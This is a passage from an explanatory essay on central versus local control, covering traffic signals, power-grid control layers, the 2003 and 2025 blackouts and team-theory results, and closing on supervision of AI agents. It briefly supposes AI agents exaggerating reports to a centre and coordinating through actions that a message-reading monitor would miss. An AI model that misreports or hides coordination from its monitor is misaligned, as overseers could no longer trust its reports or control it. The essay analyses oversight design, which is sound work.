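A sound rule can still work badly when a sensor fails. If a detector on a side street stops detecting cars, Gershenson's counter stays at zero and the waiting cars never get a green light. If the detector reports a car that isn't there, the counter grows at every step and the main road has to stop regularly for an empty street. A maximum red time based on a clock would solve the first problem, and a minimum green time would limit the damage from the second.

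In a central system, a bad measurement can affect more than one intersection, because the computer uses it to calculate timings for a whole region. But a central computer can also compare detectors. If one detector counts 300 vehicles heading towards the next, and the next counts only 20, something is probably broken. A controller that has data only from its own approaches has less to compare.

Learned controllers are especially vulnerable to sensor failures. Nguyen and colleagues point out that controllers that rely on more complex descriptions of traffic are more sensitive to missing data. Mei, Li and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Traffic Signal Control under Missing Data*, call existing methods inapplicable where some intersections have no sensors. One remedy is to reconstruct the data before the controller uses it. Li et al. (2025), in *RobustLight*, trained a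 model to restore noisy, missing or deliberately falsified measurements, and improved recovery by up to 50%.

Another remedy is to act only when the benefit is clear. In *A self-organizing system for urban traffic control* (Płaczek, 2014), each controller predicts a range of possible delays for every action because drivers' speeds vary unpredictably. Suppose keeping the current green light would cause 30 to 40 vehicle-seconds of delay. If switching would cause 15 to 25, the controller switches. If switching would cause 25 to 45, the benefit is uncertain and the controller can keep the current green. To prevent drivers from waiting indefinitely, a street that has reached a maximum waiting time gets a green light regardless of the predictions. Płaczek's ranges allow for differences between drivers, but wider ranges could also allow for a sensor that may be faulty.

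Lost communication affects some local methods more than others. Gershenson's rule is unaffected because it sends no messages. A Surtrac intersection without its neighbours' forecasts can still plan for the cars its own detectors register, though not as far ahead. Max pressure depends on queue data from the next road. If the controller in the earlier example treated that missing figure as zero, it would calculate the main road's pressure as 12 instead of 5.4 and send cars towards a queue it could not detect.

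Under central control, a broken connection cuts off instructions to the roadside equipment, so it needs a backup. Some advanced systems, including SCOOT, keep precalculated timings as a contingency plan, according to *schedule driven intersection control*. Lucerne's local system stores a fixed-time plan for the same purpose. If adaptive control fails, both kinds of system therefore fall back on fixed timings, the least adaptive form of signal control.

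If the electricity fails too, the signal goes dark and drivers have to decide among themselves who goes first. *MalLight* (2024) lists floods, hurricanes, ageing equipment and cyberattacks among the causes, and proposes a way for the working signals to coordinate around the dark one.

A fallback also needs a trigger. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Jiang and others that switches from a learned controller to a simple repeating cycle when the quality of its sensor data drops. This works when a detector goes silent or produces nonsense, but plausible wrong readings are harder to catch because the controller keeps using them as normal.

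## How do power grids combine local and central control, and where does it fail?

Power grids also divide control between local equipment and control centres, but they have to respond much faster than traffic signals. Power lines store hardly any energy, so generators have to match demand from second to second. Engineers therefore use layered control, in which generators respond first, a regional computer corrects the result over the next few minutes, and operators or markets change the plan over longer periods.

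### A signal that every generator can measure

Conventional generators in a connected grid turn in step and produce alternating current at the same frequency, normally 50 cycles per second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When customers draw less than the turbines supply, the frequency rises.

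Apart from brief local swings, frequency is the same everywhere on the grid, so a generator can detect a shortage 1,000 kilometres away without receiving a message. Traffic signals and AI agents have no equivalent measure of the state of the whole city or team.

Grid frequency shows only whether total supply matches total demand. It doesn't show which power plant has failed, which lines are overloaded or where the voltage is too high. The blackouts of 2003 and 2025 both began with problems that frequency doesn't show.

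### From seconds to hours

The fastest layer is droop control. Each generator automatically raises its output when the frequency falls and lowers it when the frequency rises. The droop setting is the percentage change in frequency that would move the generator through its full range of output. With 4% droop at 50 Hz, a fall of 2 Hz would call for an increase equal to the generator's entire capacity, and smaller falls call for proportionally less. Generators with a total capacity of 40,000 MW therefore have a joint response of

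40,000 MW / (0.04 × 50 Hz) = 20,000 MW per Hz

If the grid then loses 1,000 MW from another plant, the frequency falls by 0.05 Hz, to 49.95 Hz, before the remaining generators make up the difference. A 400 MW generator contributes 10 MW and a 40 MW generator contributes 1 MW, so each contributes in proportion to its size without communicating with the others. These figures hold only if all the generators have spare capacity. If half were already at full output, the response would be only 10,000 MW per Hz and the frequency would fall twice as far.

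Droop control stops the frequency from falling but can't bring it back to 50 Hz, because at 50 Hz every generator would return to its scheduled output and the grid would be short 1,000 MW again.

Automatic generation control restores the frequency over the following minutes. Each part of the grid, or control area, has a control centre that is responsible for its balance. Every few seconds, a computer there calculates the area control error:

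area control error = (actual − scheduled net exports) + B × (actual − normal frequency)

B is the frequency bias, the droop response that engineers expect from the area, in MW per Hz. A negative error means the area is producing too little, and the computer signals selected power plants to produce more.

Suppose the grid has two areas. West has 10,000 MW of the remaining capacity and East has 30,000 MW, so their values of B are 5,000 and 15,000. West loses the 1,000 MW plant. At 49.95 Hz, droop control has added 250 MW in West and 750 MW in East, and the extra 750 MW flows from East to West. The errors are:

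West: −750 + 5,000 × (−0.05) = −1,000 MW

East: +750 + 15,000 × (−0.05) = 0 MW

The two centres could not tell from frequency alone where the loss occurred. The formula also includes the flow between the areas, so it assigns the whole correction to West. As West's plants add 1,000 MW, the frequency returns to 50 Hz and East's generators return to their schedules.

This works only if B, the setting that links the two layers, is about right. If East's engineers had set it at 20,000, East's error would have been −250 MW, and its plants would have begun to correct a shortage in West, even though both layers were following their rules.

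The slowest layer is re-dispatch, in which operators or markets change which plants run and how power flows through the network. One aim is to keep the grid "N-1 secure", meaning it could lose any single line or plant without overloading the rest. Suppose three parallel lines each carry 300 MW and can safely carry up to 500 MW. If one fails, the other two can safely carry 450 MW each. But a second failure would put 900 MW on the last line, so operators have to reduce the flow before that happens. In 2003, North American rules required them to do this within 30 minutes.

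In automatic load shedding, a last resort, local automatic switches called relays disconnect groups of customers when the grid's frequency falls below a set level, such as 49 Hz. Like the traffic rule that overrides the priority index, this interrupts normal operation at a threshold to protect the system. Other relays protect individual lines and generators by disconnecting them when their current or voltage appears dangerous. These relays have to act within a fraction of a second to prevent damage, and they do so regardless of how the disconnection will affect the rest of the grid.

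### Giving more control to households and small generators

Solar panels, batteries and electric cars have added millions of small devices to the grid, and a control centre would need a large communication network to direct them. Decentral Smart Grid Control would instead use cheap meters that measure the grid's frequency and set the local price of electricity. The price would rise when the frequency falls, which would encourage customers to use less and producers to supply more.

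Schäfer, Grabow and colleagues (2015), in *Taming Instabilities in Power Grid Networks by Decentralized Control*, tested the idea in a mathematical model. They assumed that the price changes in proportion to the frequency deviation, and that people and devices respond in proportion to the price, which gives

power at time t = P − γ × (frequency deviation at time t − τ)

P is the normal power, positive for a producer and negative for a consumer. γ is the strength of the response, and τ is the delay between a change in frequency and the response.

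The delay can make the scheme dangerous. Suppose a disturbance makes the frequency swing up and down once every two seconds, and devices respond after one second. They cut demand in response to low frequency, but the cut takes effect when the frequency is already high and pushes it higher. The next response is also mistimed, so the swings grow. Schäfer and colleagues found this instability at a delay of about one second in a network of one producer and three consumers. It occurs only when the response is stronger than the grid's natural damping, so a weak response would be safer but less useful.

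The proposed remedy was to make devices respond to the average frequency over a period instead of the latest reading. A two-second average cancels a two-second swing almost completely, but a lasting shortage still lowers the average. With this change, the small network was stable for all delays up to about 7 seconds but always became unstable beyond 8.7 seconds.

At some delays, such as 1.4 seconds, a disturbance seemed to die away quickly but later grew again, which a short test could miss. Schäfer and colleagues therefore simulated 1,500 seconds after each disturbance. They also found that the scheme suited networks with many small producers, which needed shorter averaging periods and less line capacity than networks with a few large ones. However, their simple model gave every device the same delay and averaging period, and real customers may not respond to prices in such a regular way.

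Other designs keep a central layer for information. *Decentralized Frequency Control using Packet-based Energy Coordination* (Mavalizadeh, Duffaut Espinosa and Almassalkhi, 2020) proposes a scheme in which an electric water heater requests permission from a central program, called an aggregator, to use a fixed amount of energy. Once it has permission, the heater measures the grid's frequency itself and uses a threshold to determine its response. The aggregator doesn't direct these responses, but it can count the requests it has accepted to estimate how much help the heaters could give in an emergency. The paper tests this estimate on 400,000 simulated devices.

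The next step, returning the frequency to exactly 50 Hz, is harder to decentralize. Engineers call this secondary control, and its usual form is automatic generation control. In a microgrid, a small local grid that can run by itself, the obvious local method fails if the generators' meters disagree. Each generator keeps adjusting its output until its own meter shows 50 Hz. If one meter reads 0.01 Hz too high, it shows 50 Hz when an accurate one shows 49.99 Hz, so one generator keeps raising its output while the other lowers it, and the two never settle.

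In distributed secondary control, neighbouring generators exchange messages. Each generator responds to its own meter, but also compares its correction with its neighbours' and moves towards theirs. The corrections converge, and the generators share the extra work without a central computer. Small meter errors then leave a small error in the frequency instead of keeping the generators working against each other indefinitely. Even with a shared signal, generators need some communication to agree on which of them supply the missing power, and the method depends on those messages arriving.

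### August 2003: a control room without alarms

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight U.S. states and Ontario lost power, some of them for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio.

At 13:31 a FirstEnergy generating unit called Eastlake 5 shut down. The operators did not check whether the grid could withstand another loss. At about 14:14 the software that produced their alarms stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it until the memory overflowed. The software had no alarm for its own failure, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was running normally.

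When the main server failed at 14:41, its programs moved to a backup server, but the alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. This was a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason. The computers automatically paged the IT staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem. The alarms were still not working, but the IT staff did not ask the operators about them.

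FirstEnergy had failed to trim the trees near its power lines. Starting at 15:05, three of its main lines and a smaller one touched trees and disconnected. This was another common-cause failure, because one lapse in maintenance disabled several lines that were supposed to back one another up. NERC, the North American grid reliability organization, reported in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that operators took more than 90 minutes to suspect that the alarms had failed.

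The computer failure also shows the difference between coordination and oversight. The servers that ran FirstEnergy's alarms also ran its automatic generation control, which was down for about 14 minutes and later for another 13. The task force found no sign that this outage contributed to the blackout. The power plants could run for a short time without central coordination. Losing the alarms did far more harm because the operators didn't know they needed to intervene.

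A few charts in the control room did not depend on the failed servers and worked all afternoon. They mainly showed frequency, which was of little use to the operators because a grid can have enough power in total while individual lines are overloaded.

The rest of FirstEnergy's system was still collecting correct data and sending it to a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, and to MISO, the regional organization responsible for monitoring FirstEnergy's grid, so both had better information than FirstEnergy's own operators. At 14:32, American Electric Power called to say that a line had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm about it, and they discounted such warnings based on their outdated data.

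MISO was in a poor position to overrule them. Its program for estimating the condition of the grid lacked current data about a line in southern Ohio. The line had almost no physical effect on FirstEnergy, but the program could not work properly without the data. MISO did not fully recognize the danger until 16:04. MISO also had no formal authority over FirstEnergy, because the company had not signed the necessary agreement. The task force concluded that MISO should have issued instructions anyway.

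### How the relays spread the outage

The local failures began with the trees, but relays spread the outage far beyond Ohio. When a line disconnects, its power moves at once to other lines. Some relays detect a distant short circuit by dividing the voltage by the current, since a short circuit makes this ratio very low. A heavy load can also lower the ratio. If the voltage falls by 10% and the current doubles, the ratio falls to 45% of normal even though the line is undamaged. If a relay then disconnects the line, even more power shifts to the remaining ones.

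The task force mapped the operations of these backup relays, known as zone 3 relays, as the outage spread. A major line between eastern and northern Ohio disconnected at 16:05:57, and by 16:12 the north-eastern grid had broken into several islands. Operators had about an hour to act after the first tree contact, but only six minutes remained once the relays began to spread the outage.

Load shedding could have stopped the blackout earlier. Silverstein, one of the investigators, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* that cutting 1,500 MW of demand in northern Ohio would probably have kept the outage local. FirstEnergy's operators did not cut demand, partly because they were unaware of the danger. FirstEnergy also lacked an adequate automatic scheme for disconnecting customers around Cleveland and Akron when the voltage fell. Such a scheme would have given the area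 a local safeguard that did not depend on the control room.

Other failures came from the rules and settings that connected local equipment with central control. FirstEnergy used voltage limits that did not reflect when its grid would become unstable, and the regional reliability council never checked them independently. MISO and the neighbouring coordinator, PJM, had no joint procedure for problems near their common boundary. NERC's standards were voluntary and often vague, and nobody could make a company correct weaknesses found in an audit. The task force's first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties.

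The 2003 blackout is poor evidence for either purely central or purely local control. A single failure left a control room without accurate information about the grid, and local devices then made the problem worse because each protected only its own equipment.

### April 2025: too much voltage

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 members from grid operators and regulators to investigate, led by two experts from countries the blackout did not affect. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as the most severe in Europe for over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

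Voltage differs from place to place, so unlike frequency it can't serve as a common signal for the whole grid. Operators control it mainly with reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A long line with little load supplies reactive power. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) explains that this is why high voltage is common on sunny days, when local solar panels meet much of the demand and the main lines carry less.

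Most large wind and solar plants in Spain absorbed reactive power, which lowers voltage, in a fixed proportion to their output. For example, a solar plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 after cutting production to 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high. These plants therefore added to the rise in voltage when they cut production, whereas droop control makes generators oppose a change in frequency.

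Shortly after noon the grid began to oscillate, with power surging back and forth between regions. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure, reducing Spanish exports and reconnecting lines within Spain. The oscillations stopped, but the lines now carried less power, so the voltage rose. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had been low during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and someone had to switch on the rest by hand.

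Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and ENTSO-E give the following sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, small ones lose another 208 MW, and voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
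| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The remaining alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at the remaining plants and caused more of them to disconnect. An overvoltage relay protects its own plant by shutting it down, but here that increased the danger to the next plant. The first two large disconnections were 19 seconds apart and the rest followed almost at once, so operators had no time to switch on more reactors.

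Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. It was designed as a last resort for a shortage of power, but this emergency began with high voltage. The relays respond to low frequency, which appeared only after many generators had gone offline. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage, and it can cut off useful rooftop solar panels.

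### Which layer failed in Spain?

The main failure of central control was the lack of fast voltage control. Power Magazine reports that in the panel's simulations, a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Operators had little time to use the reactors they had, and the procedure for stopping oscillations had an unwanted effect on voltage. More inertia, the spinning mass that slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe's grid.

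There were local failures too. Some generators had protection settings below the required voltage limits, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass. Several large conventional power plants did not provide the reactive power that the operator expected. Data from two manufacturers indicated that rooftop solar systems also disconnected as the voltage rose. Grid operators could neither monitor nor control most of these systems.

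But many of these local faults came from system-wide rules. Spain allowed voltage on its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, compared with the usual European limit of 420. Older generators had to stay connected only up to 435 kilovolts, and newer ones up to 440, so the older ones had no margin above the highest voltage the operator could allow. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the grid voltage at one of the Badajoz disconnections measured 435.4 kilovolts, although the loss of the plant may already have affected that reading.

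Renewable plants kept to a fixed proportion partly because of the rules. EPRI (2025), a research institute for the electricity industry, notes that Spain had long required these plants to be able to control voltage but had not used the capability. Industry associations quoted by Strategic Energy said the plants were not legally allowed to help control voltage. According to UKERC, the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had asked for a rule change and was waiting for the regulator's approval. Spain changed the rule on 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout.

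Even the official scale for classifying incidents was poorly suited to such a fast event, because excessive voltage qualifies as a violation only after 30 seconds. The part of the panel's report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026) shows that voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds. The high voltage there helped cause the blackout, but neither it nor the earlier oscillations qualified as violations.

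How much blame each layer deserves is disputed. Red Eléctrica (2025) called for a review of generators' protection settings to prevent incorrect disconnections. *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout* (Giorgi, 2025) reports that the government's investigation found premature disconnections, but also poor planning and too little capacity to control voltage.

Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, blames the central layer. Rouco and two colleagues estimated how much generation the grid around a substation near Seville could lose before voltage ran out of control. They estimated this margin at 1,268 MW for 12:30, less than the 1,635 MW lost in the three main disconnections that the government's committee listed. If the operator had scheduled the same gas-fired plants in southern Spain as it did two days later, the margin would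 have been 2,758 MW. Without the line and reactor switching between 12:00 and 12:30, it would have been 2,964 MW.

These estimates suggest that better central planning could have absorbed the local failures. However, Endesa and Iberdrola, two power companies that own generators, commissioned the study and supplied the data it used to reconstruct the grid. The last figure is also less useful than it looks, because the switching helped to stop the oscillations. Leaving it out would have avoided one problem but might have prolonged the oscillations. The panel had data from many more companies and found no single cause, though assigning legal responsibility was outside its remit.

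ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) recommends changes that would strengthen both local and central control. Generators would respond automatically to the voltage at their own connection, much as they already respond to frequency, and reactors would switch on without an operator. Control centres would get live data on how much reactive power was still available. Grid operators would also check that protection settings suited the whole system, and investigate unexpected disconnections during normal operation. According to the report, the technology for these changes already exists.

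Rouco points out that on 22 and 24 April, voltage at a substation in western Spain had risen and fallen by tens of kilovolts within minutes. Those swings did not cause a blackout, but they gave operators four to six days' warning that voltage control was not working properly.

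## When is it better to decide centrally, and when locally?

A control centre can account for how the parts of a system affect one another, but its data cost money to collect and are always somewhat out of date. A local controller has current data about its own situation but little about the rest of the system. In Spain in 2025, relays disconnected power plants within seconds, regardless of the effect on other plants, while operators who could consider the whole grid had no time to act. The better choice depends on whether the centre's delay or the local controller's missing information does more harm.

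### A model with two sites

The following model is only an illustration, but it allows an exact comparison. Two sites each have a need that changes over time, such as the seconds of green light that traffic requires. Because the sites affect each other, the right action at each one is

own need + k × the other site's need

The coupling strength k is 0 when the sites are independent and 1 when the other site's need matters as much as the site's own. Each need drifts at random with variance s² per minute, so a figure that was correct d minutes ago now has an expected squared error of d · s². The other site's need varies around a known average with variance v.

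| Arrangement | Information used | Expected squared error at each site |
|---|---|---|
| Centre decides for both sites | Both needs, d minutes old | d · s² · (1 + k²) |
| Each site acts alone | Its own current need and the other's average | k² · v |
| Mixed | Its own current need and the other's need, d minutes old | k² · d · s² |

Suppose s² = 1, v = 16 and k = 0.5. The centre's error is then 1.25 × d, where d is its delay in minutes, and a site that acts alone has an error of 4. The centre therefore does better than a site acting alone only if its delay is under 3.2 minutes. The mixed arrangement has an error of 0.25 × d, which is smaller than the centre's at any delay, because each site has current information about its own need and only its information about the other site is late. Power grids similarly combine a fast local layer with a slower central one.

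The formulas assume that needs drift freely. They hold only for delays well under 16 minutes, because a freely drifting need would not stay near its average. If needs instead tend to return to the average and everyone allows for this in their forecasts, the limit rises from 3.2 minutes to about 3.6, and the mixed arrangement is still best. Real systems can also become unpredictable much faster than this. Lämmer and Helbing note that even very small road networks with simple switching rules can behave chaotically.

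The model leaves out the cost of communication, dishonest reports and conflicting goals. All three can change the answer.

### How much communication does a team need?

Arrow points out in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* that the case for decentralization depends on messages taking time and effort, since otherwise everyone could send all their information to one place. Team theory studies groups whose members share a goal but have different information, and asks what each member should find out and how each should act on it. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) traces the field to work by Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner in 1972.

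In the same year, Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, modelled a manager who divides a scarce material among n production units. Each unit has its own manager, who has information about local conditions and chooses a production technique. They compared full communication with a single exchange, in which the resource manager announces a price and each unit replies with the amount it wants at that price. Compared with no communication, the single exchange gains nearly as much as full communication when there are many units. If the total supply is fixed, their model implies that

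share of the full benefit = (1 − q²) / (1 − q² · (n − 1)/n)

where q measures how strongly the best technique depends on the amount of material received. With q² = 0.5, the share is 67% for two units, 91% for ten and 99% for a hundred. A unit's manager has no information about the other units' orders, but with a hundred units these roughly average out, so the manager can predict how much material will arrive. Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, reached a similar conclusion under more general assumptions. If a centre allocates resources using full information, telling local managers about one another's conditions adds almost nothing to average output in a large team.

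This supports a small central layer, but only for units that affect one another through a shared pool and whose local conditions vary independently. Neighbouring intersections don't meet these conditions, because a platoon of vehicles from the previous signal arrives at one particular intersection, and traffic elsewhere does not average it out.

The number of units also affects the delay. *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner, 1993) treats managers as information processors of limited capacity and judges an organization by how many managers it needs and how long a decision takes. If a report or summary takes a minute to read, one manager needs 64 minutes to read 64 reports. Nine managers need only 16 minutes if eight of them read eight reports each at the same time and the ninth then reads their eight summaries, but the ninth never sees the full reports.

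*Can Decentralized Control Outperform Centralized?* (Ballotta, Jovanović and Schenato, 2021) studies networks in which each extra communication link slows all the others, as on a shared wireless channel. The agents form a ring and try to keep to a common value despite random disturbances. More links give each agent more information, which reduces one part of the error, but the longer delay increases another part. One reason is that an agent that corrects strongly on old data can overshoot, so it has to correct more gently.

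According to *Optimal Network Topology of Multi-Agent Systems subject to Computation and Communication Latency* (2021), using data from every agent is best if the delay does not depend on the number of links. For a ring of five agents with the simplest dynamics, the paper's formulas imply that communicating only with immediate neighbours gives an error 19% higher than communicating with everyone, if the delay is the same. The error is proportional to the delay, so neighbours-only communication is better once communicating with everyone makes the delay more than 19% longer. Ballotta and colleagues use "centralized" in this paper to mean that every agent exchanges data with every other, so their result is about how widely to share information, not whether one computer should decide.

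### Simple problems with complicated answers

In the two-site model, each site's best rule is a simple weighted sum. *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) shows that this is not true of decentralized problems in general, using an example with only two controllers.

The problem starts with a random number that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The upstream controller receives the exact number and can change it, for a penalty of 0.04 times the square of the change. The downstream controller then receives a reading of the new number with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. It can subtract any amount from the new number without penalty, but the square of the remainder is added to the total penalty. If the downstream controller also received the exact number, the upstream controller could leave it unchanged and the downstream controller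 could subtract all of it, for a total penalty of zero.

A linear rule changes a number in fixed proportion to its size. The best pair of linear rules has an average cost of 0.96. In Witsenhausen's alternative, the upstream controller moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. Moving 3.2 to 5 costs 0.04 × 1.8², or about 0.13. If the downstream controller then reads 4.3, it can be almost certain that the number is 5, because the only other possibility is −5, so it subtracts 5. The average cost falls to 0.40.

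The upstream controller's action works partly as a message, because it makes the situation easier for the next controller to interpret. Traffic signals can do something similar by grouping cars into a platoon, which the next signal can serve more easily than the same cars spread out. A monitor who reads only agents' messages to one another could therefore miss coordination through their actions.

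Witsenhausen's two-value rule is better than any linear rule but is not the best possible. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) establishes when linear rules are optimal. They always are if the starting number varies at most half as much as the reading error. When the starting number has a standard deviation of 5, as it does here, linear rules become optimal only if the penalty on upstream changes rises almost a hundredfold, from 0.04 to about 3.9 per squared unit.

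When linear rules are not optimal, the best upstream rule has no "tame" description, so it cannot be, for example, a formula made of finitely many polynomial pieces. The ratio of the new number to the original keeps fluctuating, however large the original is. But the proof concerns the exact optimum, and Lu and Li do not claim that simpler rules must perform noticeably worse, so an engineer could still use a simple rule that comes close.

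Even when there are only finitely many rules, finding the best ones can be infeasible. Suppose two agents each observe one of ten possible values and choose one of four actions. One decision-maker who saw both observations would compare 16 pairs of actions in each of 100 situations, or 1,600 comparisons in total. If each agent sees only its own observation, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, pairs of rules, and changing one agent's action for one value can affect ten situations. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986), in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*, showed that this team problem and a discrete version of Witsenhausen's are NP-complete, which means that no method can solve all large cases efficiently unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

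Finding ideal timings for a whole network of traffic signals is hard, and so is finding good local rules, but designers of local rules have months to do it before installation. A central computer has to find new timings while traffic is moving. Gershenson (2019) argues in *Guiding the Self-organization of Cyber-Physical Systems* that the number of cars changes at every cycle, faster than anyone can optimize for it. In practice, both methods rely on approximate solutions.

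### When reports are biased

In the two-site model, stronger coupling favours central decisions over decisions made by each site in isolation. Alonso and colleagues show that stronger coupling can have the opposite effect when the people who report to the centre have their own interests. In their model, each of a company's two divisions benefits from decisions that suit its local market, but the company also gains if the two divisions' decisions match. Each division's manager has private information about its market and cares more about that division's profits than about the other's.

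Headquarters cares about both divisions equally, so managers tell it more than they tell each other. But as matching becomes more important, headquarters gives less weight to local conditions, and managers exaggerate to compensate. If headquarters goes only halfway towards each request, a manager who wants 10 has a reason to ask for 20. When the managers decide for themselves, they exaggerate less as matching becomes more important, because a mismatch would hurt them both.

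Local decisions can therefore be better even when coordination is extremely important. If the divisions are the same size and need coordination equally, local decisions are always better when the managers' interests are closely enough aligned. One of the paper's examples is General Motors, which in 1923 set up a committee where engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas, but left the divisions in control of their own work.

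This depends on headquarters being unable to commit in advance to how it will use the reports. It does not apply to traffic detectors, which can fail but have no reason to exaggerate. AI agents might have a reason to exaggerate, for example if their training rewarded each agent for finishing its own task.

### Gershenson's criteria

Gershenson offers a more general guide, based on the direction in which causes run, the complexity of the problem and how much the parts differ:

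| Control | Causes run | Complexity | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | From the whole to the parts | Low | Similar or different |
| Distributed | From the parts to the whole | High | Similar |
| Self-organizing | Both ways | High | Similar or different |

The complexity criterion comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a controller needs at least as much variety as the system it controls. A hundred two-phase signals have about 10³⁰ possible combinations, while each signal's own controller chooses between two phases. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty of central control, because signals at opposite ends of a city hardly affect each other and a central computer can treat them separately.

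Distributed control suits systems whose parts are similar, because each local solution is based on the assumption that the other local problems resemble its own. According to one sentence in the paper, the parts must differ, but this is probably a mistake because it contradicts both the table and the argument before it.

One of the paper's examples falls between central command and purely local control. In December 2016, researchers put up signs at a busy Mexico City metro station that showed where the train doors would be and asked people to leave space for passengers getting off. Passengers began to queue, sometimes up the stairs, although nobody had suggested it. The planners had changed how people interacted without directing anyone, and the scheme later spread to other stations.

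The criteria are a useful first check, but they give no thresholds and leave out delay, sensor quality and the consequences of failure. Self-organizing control also looks suitable for almost every complex problem in the table. Gershenson's main objection to it is that it may be harder to design and test, which is a serious drawback where a mistake could do lasting harm.

### Conditions that favour each

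Changing one number at a time in the two-site model shows how much several conditions matter:

| Case | Centre beats isolated sites if its delay is under | Centre beats the mixed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.2 minutes | Never |
| Needs drift faster (s² = 4) | 48 seconds | Never |
| Weak coupling (k = 0.1) | About 10 seconds | Never |
| Strong coupling (k = 1) | 8 minutes | Never |
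| Poor local sensors (error variance of 2) | 4.8 minutes | If its delay is under 2 minutes |

Local decisions are better when conditions change fast, provided it is already clear who should act. If several sites could deal with the same problem, each may wait for another, or all may act at once. The abstract of a 1990 paper by Patrick Bolton and Joseph Farrell, on Columbia Business School's *Organizations & Markets* page, describes this delay and duplication as drawbacks of decentralization. In their view, decentralization works well when problems can wait or when much of the relevant information is private. It is therefore better for a centre to assign a problem that is urgent and that any of the sites could solve.

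Central control is better when the sites are strongly coupled, though regular messages between sites may be enough. With weak coupling, central control with a delay of even 15 seconds does worse than local control that takes no account of other sites.

Good local sensing favours local decisions. The last row of the table is for a centre that can remove sensor errors completely by comparing sites. If such a centre is fast, it is better than the mixed arrangement, because current data are of little use if they are wrong. A centre that can't check the sensors has the same errors as the sites and adds a delay.

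The case for a single decision-maker is stronger when inconsistent decisions would do more harm. Suppose two AI agents share a budget of $100, and each sees the full amount available and spends $60. Either purchase would have been fine alone, but together they exceed the budget. A central decision-maker could prevent this without approving every purchase by giving each agent a $50 limit in advance, but the limit would sometimes block a purchase that the shared budget could have covered.

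An average error doesn't show how rare or severe failures are, and both matter. An error of 100 once in 10,000 decisions adds as much to the expected squared error as an error of 1 in every decision, but only the larger error might destroy a transformer. If a type of failure occurs at each site once in 1,000 days, local staff see it about once in three years, while staff at a centre responsible for 1,000 sites see it about once a day. This is a reason to collect reports of rare failures centrally and learn from them.

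The risk of serious mistakes is a weaker reason to decide centrally. If 1,000 sites each have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious mistake each day, about one site a day will make one. If a centre with the same chance of a mistake decides for all of them, the average number of affected sites per day is the same, but all 1,000 fail together about once every three years. Identical software at every site could also make them fail together, even without a centre.

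There is time for a central review before anyone acts if severe harm develops slowly. But if it can happen within seconds, the local equipment or agent has to be able to stop by itself, and the centre can help only by setting the right threshold for stopping beforehand.

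## What goes wrong when one supervisor watches every AI agent?

A single supervisor for every agent is like a traffic control room. This arrangement has advantages, but its main weakness is that agents can produce cases much faster than the supervisor can handle them.

### The case for one supervisor

One supervisor can apply the same rules to every agent, which matters because judgements about risk vary a lot. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model play three reviewers and label 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a software package. The cautious reviewer considered 45 safe, and the pragmatic one considered 87 safe. If two such reviewers supervised different departments, the same action could go ahead in one and be blocked in the other. People might agree more than these simulated reviewers did. Members of a single team can disagree too, but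 a team with one head can settle disagreements with a common rule.

A single supervisor can also act on the whole system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "singular governance" for a system in which one organization governs every agent. When several organizations put their agents into a shared system, none of them can act on the whole system. The 2003 blackout showed how harmful this can be, since the regional monitor, MISO, had no formal authority over FirstEnergy.

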